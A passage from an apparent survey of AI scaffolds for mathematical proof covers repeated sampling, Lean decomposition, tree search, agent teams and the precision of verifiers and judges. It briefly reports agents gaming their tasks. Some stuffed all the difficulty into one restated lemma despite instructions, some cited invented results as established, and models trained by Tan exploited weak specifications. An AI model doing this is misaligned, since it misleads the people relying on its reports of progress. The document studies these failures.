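| Opus 4.8 max | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Uneven difficulty reduced the gain from repeated calls. Ten direct calls to GPT-5.6 Sol covered 13.8% of the set, whereas they would have covered 45% if every theorem had the average p of 0.058. The order of the models can also depend on k. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better at the xhigh setting on the first call, but covered more theorems at the high setting over ten calls.

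Repeated attempts also give an unreliable judge more chances to accept a wrong proof, which could inflate the multi-attempt columns. A judge that passes only 0.5% of wrong proofs would add almost five percentage points of false coverage over ten calls. The judges here seem stricter than that. Opus 4.8 at its high setting submitted 3,980 direct proofs, ten per theorem, and the judges accepted proofs of only four theorems. An author also read ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all ten correct. Wrong proofs from stronger models may be more convincing, but false acceptances probably account for only a small part of the gains.

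### Many short attempts, one long one, or revision

Extra attempts cost money that could instead pay for a longer attempt or for rounds of revision. In TCSAlgBench, one discussion run beat ten direct calls for all eight GPT and Opus configurations. Averaged over those eight, ten direct calls used about 178,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens, while a discussion run used 454,000 input tokens and 51,000 output tokens. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so revision probably cost about the same or less. The discussion run also returned a single proof, whereas someone would have to find the correct one among the ten direct answers. Fable 5 was the exception and did better with ten direct calls.

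In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) offer an explanation for why the answer varies. They divide a proof into discovery, finding a strategy that works, and execution, turning that strategy into a complete proof. If a model always completes a proof soon after finding the strategy, how the budget is divided makes no difference, because every block of tokens is another chance at discovery. If execution takes a long time and good strategies are rare, one long attempt is best, because splitting the budget would cut off the attempts that were on the right track. Short attempts are best when extra time doesn't help execution and a model that hasn't finished quickly never will.

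To test this, Hasan and colleagues gave four models 57 hard olympiad problems and a budget of 1.6 million output tokens per trial, divided among one to eight attempts. In separate runs, they told the model the strategy in at most 25 words, to measure execution on its own. Given the strategy, GPT-5.5 completed a proof within the first 200,000 tokens in 162 of 171 trials, so working longer could add little. Opus 4.8 had completed a proof in 113 trials by that point and in 153 by the end of the budget, so it was often worth letting Opus continue an unfinished attempt.

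Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 solved 77 of 171 trials when the budget was split into two attempts and 93 when it was split into four. However, the prompt also told the model how large its budget was, and Muse did better in its first 200,000 tokens when told it had more to use after them. Hasan and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the effect of splitting.

They also compared continuing an unfinished attempt with starting a new one, each for another 200,000 tokens. With Muse, always continuing solved an average of 9.7 fewer trials out of 171 at each decision than making the better choice on each problem would have, while always restarting solved 0.6 fewer. For the other three models, the two policies were within about one trial of each other. Research proofs are often longer than olympiad solutions, which should favor longer attempts, but the study didn't include any research proofs.

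Newer models seem to gain less from splitting a token budget across several runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long run with up to ten shorter ones at the same total number of tokens. Averaged over six models, ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. The FrontierMath sample had just 12 problems, so that reversal is weak evidence by itself, but the benefit of splitting shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. This is probably the biggest change since Brown and colleagues' paper, because the models of 2024 were much less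 able to make use of a long run.

Long runs still get stuck. On FrontierMath, 94% of the runs without feedback ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, and 6% because it ran out of tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly finds that, on competition mathematics and coding, independent answers do better than a series of answers in which the model sees its earlier ones. The proposed explanation, which Le Duc and Liberti also suspected, is that a model explores less once it has seen its earlier attempts. Revising in response to specific criticism may avoid this problem, which would fit the results on TCSAlgBench.

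In Lean, the criticism comes from the compiler. OProver's developers fixed the total number of drafts and varied how many went into revising each proof. On four of five benchmarks, 16 rounds of revision, the most they tried, worked best at medium and large budgets. On the hardest, PutnamBench, eight rounds solved 11.3% of the problems at the largest budget and 16 rounds solved 10.7%, a difference of only about four problems out of 672.

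Deng and colleagues' results contradict their paper's title when runs of similar length are compared. They tested small models that build a Lean proof one step at a time on 1,990 theorems. With five candidates per step, allowing one repair attempt for each failed candidate raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5%, but raised the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. Sampling eight candidates without repair took 200 seconds and proved 34.8%. Repair did add proofs at every sampling level they tried, and most of the benefit came from the first attempt.

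For a research lemma in ordinary prose, a sensible default is to make a few independent runs and revise the proof within each. On TCSAlgBench, using five discussion runs instead of one raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.8% to 23.6% and GPT-5.5's from 11.3% to 18.1%, but took five times the compute.

### Being right on every attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A stricter measure requires all k to be correct. If attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, coverage is almost exactly 100%, but all ten attempts are correct only 35% of the time. Given n attempts with c successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k) estimates the probability that all k are correct.

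Coverage over five attempts and the all-five rate together show how consistently a model proves the same lemmas, which a single-attempt rate does not. GPT-5.5's 40.8% on LemmaBench could mean that it always proves the same 40.8% of the lemmas and never proves the rest, in which case both measures would be 40.8%. Or it could have a 40.8% chance of proving each lemma on every attempt, in which case coverage would be 93% and the all-five rate about 1%. The truth is presumably in between, and where it lies determines whether a mathematician whose first attempt failed should pay for a second.

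McFadyen and colleagues come closest to measuring this consistency. For tasks that a model solved in at least two of five runs, they calculated the share of runs that succeeded. Newer models were more consistent on every benchmark they analyzed except one on medical questions, and on FrontierMath the improvement came mostly on the harder problems.

Coverage is the relevant measure when something reliable will check the output, such as the Lean kernel for a vetted statement, and the stricter measure is relevant when nobody will. With proofs in prose, a filter still has to pick out the correct one. In the first example, 20 attempts with p = 0.05 had a 64% chance of including a correct proof. A mathematician who picks one of the 20 at random gets a correct proof only 5% of the time, the same as from a single attempt.

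## Splitting a proof into subgoals and searching over them

A failed attempt at a long proof often contains correct steps, which a scaffold loses if it starts over. A scaffold that can check each step separately can keep the correct ones and use the rest of its budget on the others. Lean makes this practical because it allows a proof to have marked gaps.

### From a sketch to a finished proof

The marker for a gap is the word `sorry`. Lean accepts any statement whose proof is `sorry`, with a warning, so a model can outline a proof first and fill in the details later. A sketch for the earlier lemma about dense graphs might look like this in slightly simplified Lean:

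```
theorem dense_connected (G : Graph n)
    (h : edges G > (n-1)*(n-2)/2) : Connected G := by
  by_contra hG          -- suppose G is not connected
  have split : ∃ k, 1 ≤ k ∧ k ≤ n-1 ∧ Splits G k := by sorry
  have count : ∀ k, Splits G k →
      edges G ≤ k*(k-1)/2 + (n-k)*(n-k-1)/2 := by sorry
  have bound : ∀ k, 1 ≤ k → k ≤ n-1 →
      k*(k-1)/2 + (n-k)*(n-k-1)/2 ≤ (n-1)*(n-2)/2 := by sorry
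  obtain ⟨k, h1, h2, hk⟩ := split
  linarith [count k hk, bound k h1 h2]
```

`Splits G k` means that the vertices can be divided into a group of k and a group of n−k with no edge between them. The three subgoals need different kinds of work: `split` unpacks the definition of connectedness, `count` counts edges, and `bound` is algebra without graphs. The last two lines combine the subgoals and have no gaps, so Lean can confirm that together they imply the lemma before anyone has proved any of them.

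*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system that automates the rest. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, first tries to prove the theorem directly, with up to 32 passes and two corrections per pass. If that fails, GPT-5 writes a sketch, helped by library theorems from a search. Lean checks the sketch, and the system allows up to six corrections. A program then reads the sketch's syntax tree, finds every statement that ends in `sorry`, and turns each one into a separate theorem.

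The system applies the same procedure to each new theorem. If it fails to prove a subgoal directly, it sketches a proof and splits the subgoal further, down to 20 levels. Different provers can work on separate subgoals in parallel. If a branch goes too deep or its sketch keeps failing, the system returns to an ancestor and splits it differently. Once it has proved all the subgoals, it pastes each proof over the matching `sorry`. Lean should then check the merged file again, because a pasted proof can conflict with the surrounding code.

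Lean can check that a sketch splits a proof validly, but not that the split makes progress. In Davis's example, GPT-5 sketches a proof that there are infinitely many primes and leaves five gaps, the last of which restates the whole theorem. Lean accepts the sketch because any statement implies itself, but the hardest gap may be as hard to prove as the original theorem.

### What splitting gains

Suppose a proof has three steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A single pass gets all three right with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the scaffold checks each step separately and allows three tries at each, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and all three succeed with probability 0.875³, or 67%. With three attempts at the whole proof instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 33%, because all the correct steps have to occur in the same attempt.

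The advantage grows with the length of the proof. With ten such steps, allowing up to five tries at each gives a 73% chance of completing the proof in at most 50 tries. Reaching the same chance by attempting the whole proof each time would take about 1,300 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the split is valid, each check is reliable, and the steps are independent. Repeated tries at the same step must also be independent, just as complete attempts must be. If the sketch is valid only half the time and the scaffold never replaces it, the 67% falls to about 33%. If the checker accepts one wrong step in ten, the scaffold returns a proof 75% of the time, but a quarter of those proofs contain an error. Lean's kernel largely removes this problem, which is a major reason decomposition works better in Lean than in prose.

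Retrying each step separately also helps only if the difficulty is spread across the steps. If two steps always succeed and the third succeeds one time in eight, a single pass still has a 12.5% chance, but three tries per step raise it only to 33%, the same as three complete attempts.

### Choosing which partial proof to extend

When a goal can be split in several ways, the scaffold needs a method for choosing where to use its next call, and tree search is a standard one. Each node of the tree is an unfinished proof, described by its open goals, and each branch is one way to continue it, such as a single Lean command or a new split. The search repeatedly picks a node, extends it and evaluates the result. It usually picks the node with the highest score, which is an estimate of how promising the node is plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried.

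After each extension, the search updates its estimates for the nodes that led to it, back to the root, raising them if the extension went well and lowering them if it went badly. A goal can take the value of its best split, since only one split has to succeed, but a split needs all its subgoals proved, so its value is closer to the product of theirs. For example, subgoals with estimated chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a product of about 0.07, lower than the 0.125 for three subgoals at 0.5.

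Researchers used these methods well before general-purpose models could write long Lean proofs. *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) gives a short history. HyperTree Proof Search applied to theorem proving the training style of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Draft, Sketch, and Prove had a language model write a proof sketch in ordinary language, then translated it into formal steps. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, combined reinforcement learning with Lean and reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Davis's system takes its recursive splitting from POETRY, a prover for the proof language Isabelle, where splitting increased the longest proof found from 10 steps to 26.

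### Four agents on open problems

The May 2026 study *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* compares several of these designs on open problems. Chaudhuri and a team at Google DeepMind built four agents on a framework called AlphaProof Nexus:

| Agent | How copies of the agent work together | Can call AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | They don't share anything | No |
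| Basic with AlphaProof | They don't share anything | Yes |
| Evolutionary | They share a database of sketches | No |
| Full | They share a database of sketches | Yes |

Each copy of the basic agent runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop, in which the model edits a Lean file and receives the compiler's errors after each turn. If a session ends with gaps left in the proof, the model adds a comment summarizing its findings, and the next session starts from that file. In some versions, the model can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

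The database needs a way to rank unfinished proofs, which is difficult because Lean reports only whether a file compiles and which goals remain. The team had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank up to seven sketches at a time by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and chooses the next sketch from the top 64 by the highest value of

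score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the system has chosen it, and V is the total number of choices among the 64. After 100 choices, a sketch with q = 0.9 that the system has chosen 20 times scores about 1.0. A sketch with q = 0.6 that it has chosen once scores 1.6, so it goes next. Proofs of individual subgoals also spread through the database. The system stores each goal that AlphaProof has settled under a fingerprint of its exact Lean form, and reuses the result in any other sketch that contains the same goal.

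The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had formal statements in the public collection Formal Conjectures, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, and two of these had been open for 56 years. One of the two asks for an infinite set of positive integers that is not too sparse and in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks. If two larger elements lie in the same block as an element a, their sum is more than 2a and less than 3a, so a can't divide it. Remainders modulo a different prime for each block rule out the other cases.

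The agent also proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had selected and translated into Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that newer models resolved 22% to 30% of the same conjectures at a similar cost of roughly $10 each. In algebraic geometry, the agent solved two of four open problems. In optimization, it proved a faster convergence rate for a known algorithm and found the step sizes that achieve it.

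In a later comparison, the basic agent also solved all nine of those Erdős problems. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, which were among the hardest, but about twice as much on the others. When only one copy was running, drawing sketches from the database did worse than continuing from the last session, so the database seems to help mainly by coordinating parallel work. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. For these problems, a strong base model mattered more than the choice among the four scaffolds.

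However, the team chose the nine problems because the full agent had solved them, so the comparison can't identify problems that only a simpler agent would solve. The cost per solved problem also leaves out the money spent on the other 344 problems, and including failures can raise that cost substantially. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty. The budget was $300 per problem, or about $10,000 per solution with the failures included.

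Chaudhuri's team also looked at the best sketches from a sample of failed runs. The agent had often put the entire difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different form, even when instructed not to. In other sketches, it left a gap for a result it had invented but described as established in the literature. Such sketches can look nearly finished, with only one of many gaps left, even though the agent has made little progress.

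### Whether the scaffold should plan the split

The basic agent's success led Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) to test, in *h1*, whether a scaffold has to impose a decomposition. They used a simple loop that gives a model good access to Lean and lets it choose the structure of the proof. They ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the DeepMind team had also used, on five of the same Erdős problems. A single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $121 per success, whereas the full AlphaProof Nexus agent succeeded 76% of the time at $317. However, all sixteen h1 attempts at problem 125, which the full agent had solved, ended in Lean timeouts.

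They also compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which builds a dependency graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of PutnamBench's 672 competition problems in one run, at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with up to four runs and help from informal proofs, at about $1.47 per problem.

These results suggest that a strong model can often decide when to split a proof as well as a fixed procedure can. They don't show that decomposition is useless, since a model in h1 can still write helper lemmas, and some of the accepted proofs ran to thousands of lines. Weaker models may depend more on the scaffold, and the evidence for the other systems is mixed.

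In the abstract of "Gödel's Poetry", Davis reports a score of 90.4% without decomposition on miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems. The abstract describes the improvement from decomposition as significant but gives no figure. Goedel-Prover-V2 had already reached 90.4% with its own error correction, so that score is not evidence for the recursive part of the scaffold.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, on proofs that computer programs meet their specifications. With the same base model, the success rate on a pilot set was 46.2% when the model only repaired its proofs and 69.2% when the scaffold also split them and used a separate proof reviser. The reviser may account for some of the gain.

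LAMP splits the work of proving a theorem among agents rather than splitting the theorem into subgoals. A planner chooses a strategy and names the library lemmas to use, a builder writes the Lean code, and a verifier runs it. If the code fails, the system can distinguish a bad strategy from a bad implementation and send the problem back to the right agent. Srinivasan and Patawar tested LAMP on 90 theorems about combinatorics on words, the study of sequences of letters. LAMP proved 87, and a model without the scaffold proved 53. With the same base model, removing either the tools or the separation between planner and builder lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Srinivasan and Patawar also wrote the test theorems and the library LAMP uses, which probably favors LAMP, and they report that it is less competitive on general mathematics.

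In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite their own scaffold. The initial agent makes one attempt at a proof and checks it once. In each generation, agents produce altered versions of their own code, and the better versions are more likely to become parents of later versions. A program that the agents can't edit checks every proof in Lean. As the best agent improves, the system replaces easy training problems with harder ones.

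After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 separate test problems, compared with 12.7% for the initial agent. In a second run, with fixed training problems, the best agent solved 32.0%. However, Li and colleagues tested eight evolved agents from the first run and only two from the second, so the first run had more chances to produce a high score.

Changes to the scaffold could also undo earlier gains. An agent from the second generation solved 38.9% of the test problems, but one from the ninth solved 11.9%, two fewer problems than the initial agent. The ninth-generation agent had been selected for its score on the training problems, which was evidently a poor predictor of its performance on the test set. Even a single setting can have a large effect. In h1, Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns the model takes before it summarizes its work and starts with a fresh context.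 On 100 PutnamBench problems, the model solved 50 with one turn, 72 with ten and 60 with 200.

### False goals, missing definitions and easier statements

A valid sketch can contain a false subgoal. If the model leaves out the condition 1 ≤ k in `bound`, the inequality fails at k = 0, where it claims that n(n−1)/2 is at most (n−1)(n−2)/2. Lean still accepts the sketch because the false statement implies the lemma, and the provers can spend their whole budget on an impossible goal. Trying small cases would catch this error immediately. AlphaProof Nexus has a more general defense. AlphaProof tries to disprove goals as well as prove them, and the scaffold passes any disproof to the model.

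Lean's library, Mathlib, sometimes lacks the definitions needed to state a subgoal. It has no treatment of combinatorics on words, so Srinivasan and Patawar wrote 22 definitions and 71 supporting lemmas before they could test LAMP. Specialized provers trained mostly on Mathlib proved between one and eight of the pair's 90 theorems. Chaudhuri's team similarly found that its successes clustered in fields where Mathlib is mature. Even when the library covers a subject, the model has to find the right result in it. h1 solved 69 of the 100 PutnamBench problems with search and inspection tools, and 49 without them.

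The most serious problem is still that a formal statement can be easier to prove than the intended one. The DeepMind agent solved Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) under one meaning of "density," but the team then realized that the original wording was ambiguous and that other meanings fit better. The agent solved the corrected versions too. It also solved the real-valued version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, before Green explained that he meant complex-valued functions. In Tan's experiments on training models to write verified programs, the models learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solution.

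Errors that make a true statement false are easier to notice than errors that make it easy to prove, because a surprising disproof prompts people to check the statement, while an unexpectedly easy proof may just look like success. For example, Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, which exposed a missing hypothesis. For the OEIS conjectures, the DeepMind agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of the sequence. This check is useful but can't catch an error in the conjecture itself, so people also reviewed the results.

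### Large teams and Fermat's Last Theorem

By late 2026, teams of agents were decomposing entire papers and major theorems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, using plans with 44 to 147 proof steps. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The run took 11 days in August and used about six billion output tokens. The finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

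The agents followed a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which already supplied the main steps, so they didn't have to discover the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says the result reveals a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics.

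In early attempts, the main obstacle was coordination. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can see which statements are still open, search for existing theorems by plain-language description, and prove a theorem by assuming others that nobody has proved yet. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

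Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports false subgoals. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma on the basis of an argument, but another agent found a counterexample by computing a case before anyone had started on a proof. At this scale, a review that uses a few thousand tokens can save days of work.

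Prove2Me checks each theorem only against the statements that its proof uses, so the team still had to check the whole proof. They rebuilt it as a single project, ran two independent checking tools, and confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib. Checking that match matters more than reviewing all 29,500 intermediate statements. If one of them is weaker than its name suggests, the final theorem is still correct as long as the complete proof compiles.

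Splitting the proof into separate pieces made it hard to maintain. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word repeats from another file, and an update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the files. A smaller project is more relevant to a working mathematician's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to have agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

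## Filtering many candidate proofs

A scaffold that attempts a lemma 20 times in ordinary prose produces 20 texts that all look like proofs. Under the coverage metric, the lemma is solved if any of them is correct, but the mathematician sees only the one the filter returns. Repeated attempts are therefore useful only if the filter can separate correct proofs from wrong ones, which gets harder as correct proofs become rarer.

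### What a verifier's acceptance is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs and 10% of them are correct. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted proofs are wrong, even though the verifier classifies 90% of the candidates correctly.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so

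precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by t/f, which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become even. If half the candidates had been correct, the same verifier would have had 90% precision.

Now take a harder lemma, for which only 1% of candidates are correct. Acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, for a precision of 8%. More attempts don't help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a scaffold makes N independent attempts at one problem and returns a random accepted candidate, then

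chance of returning a correct proof = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate. Returning the first accepted candidate gives the same result. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the precision stays where it is.

The formula gives the following results for 20 attempts at the harder lemma. A proof has to pass all the checks, and each additional check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

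| Filter | Returns a proof | Returned proof is correct | Returns a correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| One check | 90% | 8% | 7.5% |
| Two checks | 30% | 45% | 13.7% |
| Three checks | 15% | 88% | 13.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 18% | 100% | 18.2% |

The second check makes the system return a proof much less often but nearly doubles its chance of returning a correct one, because a wrong proof is less likely to end the search early. The third check mainly helps users who want to avoid wrong proofs.

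### Why two checks are rarely independent

These gains depend on the checks making unrelated mistakes. Similar models are trained on much of the same text and tend to accept the same kinds of argument, so if one misses a gap in a proof, another may well miss it too.

Suppose that 5% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that no check of this kind catches, and that each check accepts about 5.3% of the other wrong proofs. A single check still accepts 10% of all wrong proofs. But two checks together accept 5.3% of them instead of 1%, so precision on the harder lemma rises from 8% to only 13% instead of 45%. A third check lowers precision slightly, because nearly all the remaining wrong proofs are ones that always pass, while each new check still rejects a tenth of the correct ones. An extra check raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the wrong proofs than of the correct ones.

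Iyengar found this problem in published data from eight model judges. The judges assessed solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, to competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and difficult science questions (GPQA). On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%. The extra calls made almost no difference to how often the system submitted a correct answer.

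On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points, compared with a forecast of 10 points. The forecast was too high because it applied the judges' average error rates to every question, while their accuracy varied with the question's difficulty. A judge's average error rate may therefore be misleading when applied to one hard lemma.

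These judges are far weaker than current ones, and they assessed solutions that end in a final answer rather than research proofs. Current judges could still share mistakes, though. Different kinds of checks, such as searching for counterexamples and comparing each citation with its source, are probably more independent than repeated readings by the same model.

### What each kind of filter misses

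Lean's kernel comes closest to a perfect filter. If the formal statement is right, f is practically zero, so almost every accepted proof is correct, however rare correct proofs are. Checking a formal proof takes little computing power, but writing one is expensive. Running Google DeepMind's agent cost a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem it solved.

Lean can also reject many correct prose proofs because nobody manages to translate them, so a failed translation is weak evidence against a proof. Yang and colleagues tried to formalize just the statements of their 398 theorems in theoretical computer science, and only 221 passed the compiler and their automated checks. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a collection of prose proofs whose steps were labeled by trying to check them in Lean. In a blind audit of 30 steps labeled as mathematical errors, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 to be sound. Most of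 the 13 were correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for formal reasons.

Lean also can't detect when a formal statement differs from the intended one, and model judges are only moderately good at catching this. A judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) was right about 84.5% of the statements it assessed, but only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful actually were. Mechanical tests can catch some of the mismatches that a judge overlooks. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), numerical checks exposed many defects that a model had missed when reading the statements.

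Most scaffolds use a model judge because it needs only one or a few calls per proof and can check proofs written in prose. The mathematicians who reviewed proofs for Peyronnet and colleagues agreed with 67% of the acceptances when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs, and with 83% when GPT-5 did. Gemini's lower precision may simply reflect that fewer of its proofs were correct. Gemini accepted 7% of its proofs and GPT-5 accepted 12.3%, so in both cases a little over 2% of all the proofs were wrong and accepted. Unless the judges also rejected a great many correct proofs, each accepted only about 2% to 3% of the wrong ones. These are rough estimates because the mathematicians reviewed only 44 proofs across three models.

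Changing the judge can noticeably change a score. Yang and colleagues re-scored the proofs from four scaffolds with Opus 4.8 as the judge instead of GPT-5.5. Two scaffolds gained two or three theorems, and the other two lost 12 each, falling from 84 to 72 and from 96 to 84. We can't tell from this comparison which judge was right. The researchers spot-checked ten proofs and found all ten correct, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

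Model judges often fail to notice when a citation doesn't support the claim, which is how a wrong proof got past ProofCouncil's critic on Payne and Wang's matroid problem. Yang and colleagues check for this in a separate step, comparing each cited statement with the original before the judges see the proof. This works well when the scaffold has a fixed library of prior papers, but is harder when a proof can cite anything.

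When problems have a short final answer, a scaffold can choose among candidates by voting, returning the most common answer. Voting needs no judge, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. In data that Iyengar analyzed, the accuracy of majority voting over answers from a small Llama model stayed near 43% on competition problems, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98%. Proofs have no short answer to count. A scaffold could count candidate proofs and disproofs of the lemma, but the totals give little evidence about whether any particular proof is valid.

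A scaffold can instead score the candidates and return the highest-scoring one. Iyengar tested this with a score that combined many weak verifiers. It chose a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for filtering with the judges. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Ranking also returns a candidate even if every candidate is wrong. On the harder lemma above, at least one of the 20 candidates is correct only 18% of the time, so even a perfect ranking would return a wrong proof the other 82% of the time.

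A panel of different models takes at least one call per model, but it reduces the risk that all the judges miss the same kind of error. Peyronnet and colleagues provide some evidence from a simpler task, deciding whether a lemma's statement includes all the definitions it needs. GPT-5 passed 183 of the 254 lemmas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed. Human reviewers found that all 183 were complete, but so were 17 of the 71 that GPT-5 rejected. Requiring both models to agree therefore removed all the incomplete lemmas but also some complete ones. Reversing the roles achieved little, since Gemini passed 293 of the 296 lemmas that GPT-5 had extracted. A panel needs at least one strict model, and it still misses any error that all its models miss.

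Expert reading is the most labor-intensive filter. For Aletheia's February run on First Proof, Feng and colleagues consulted at least two mathematicians on each problem that had a candidate solution. Aletheia's verifier had approved six proofs from each of two versions of the system. The experts accepted, by majority, four from one version and five from the other.

Studies use experts' verdicts as the answer key, so they don't give a straightforward error rate for the experts themselves, but experts do disagree. Seven experts split five to two over one of those proofs. None found an error, and they largely agreed about the mathematics, but they differed on whether the sketchier steps needed only minor revision. Experts also overlook problems outside their specialty, such as an earlier proof in a paper they don't know.

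### The 2024 argument about imperfect verifiers

In 2024, some researchers hoped that a cheap model could match a stronger, more expensive one by trying again until its output passed a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that this can't work in general if the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. Repeated attempts eventually produce an answer that passes, but the chance that it is correct is limited by the check's precision, which is the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. If that fraction is lower than the stronger model's success rate on a single call, the cheap model can't match it, however many attempts it makes.

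They tested the argument on short programming tasks. A program first had to pass a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set then determined whether it was correct. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models couldn't have matched one call to GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that analysis, even with nothing subtracted for the attempts themselves, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

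The best number of attempts can be small but not zero because tasks differ in difficulty. For a single task, the formula gives the same precision however many attempts are made. In the earlier collection of lemmas, half have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.002, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per lemma, 50% of the returned proofs are correct. With up to 20 attempts, the system returns far more proofs, but only 38% are correct, because most of the additional ones are wrong proofs of hard lemmas.

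The argument is still sound, but it matters less when false acceptances are rare. Iyengar shows that with N attempts, false acceptances lower the chance of a correct result by at most N × f, where f is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong proofs. For 20 attempts and f = 0.1%, that is at most two percentage points. The loss is negligible when Lean checks the proof and the formal statement is correct, and Stroebl and colleagues had already exempted proof checkers. For a model judge that accepts 2% of wrong proofs, the bound is 40 points, so 20 attempts could greatly reduce the chance of a correct result. Better base models also help by raising p, the share of candidates that are correct. If 8% of the proofs a judge accepts are correct when p is 1%, then 90% are correct when p is 50%.

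Iyengar presents later results as a replication of the 2024 work by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On one of the same sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures seem to contradict the 2024 results if the two measures are treated as the same.

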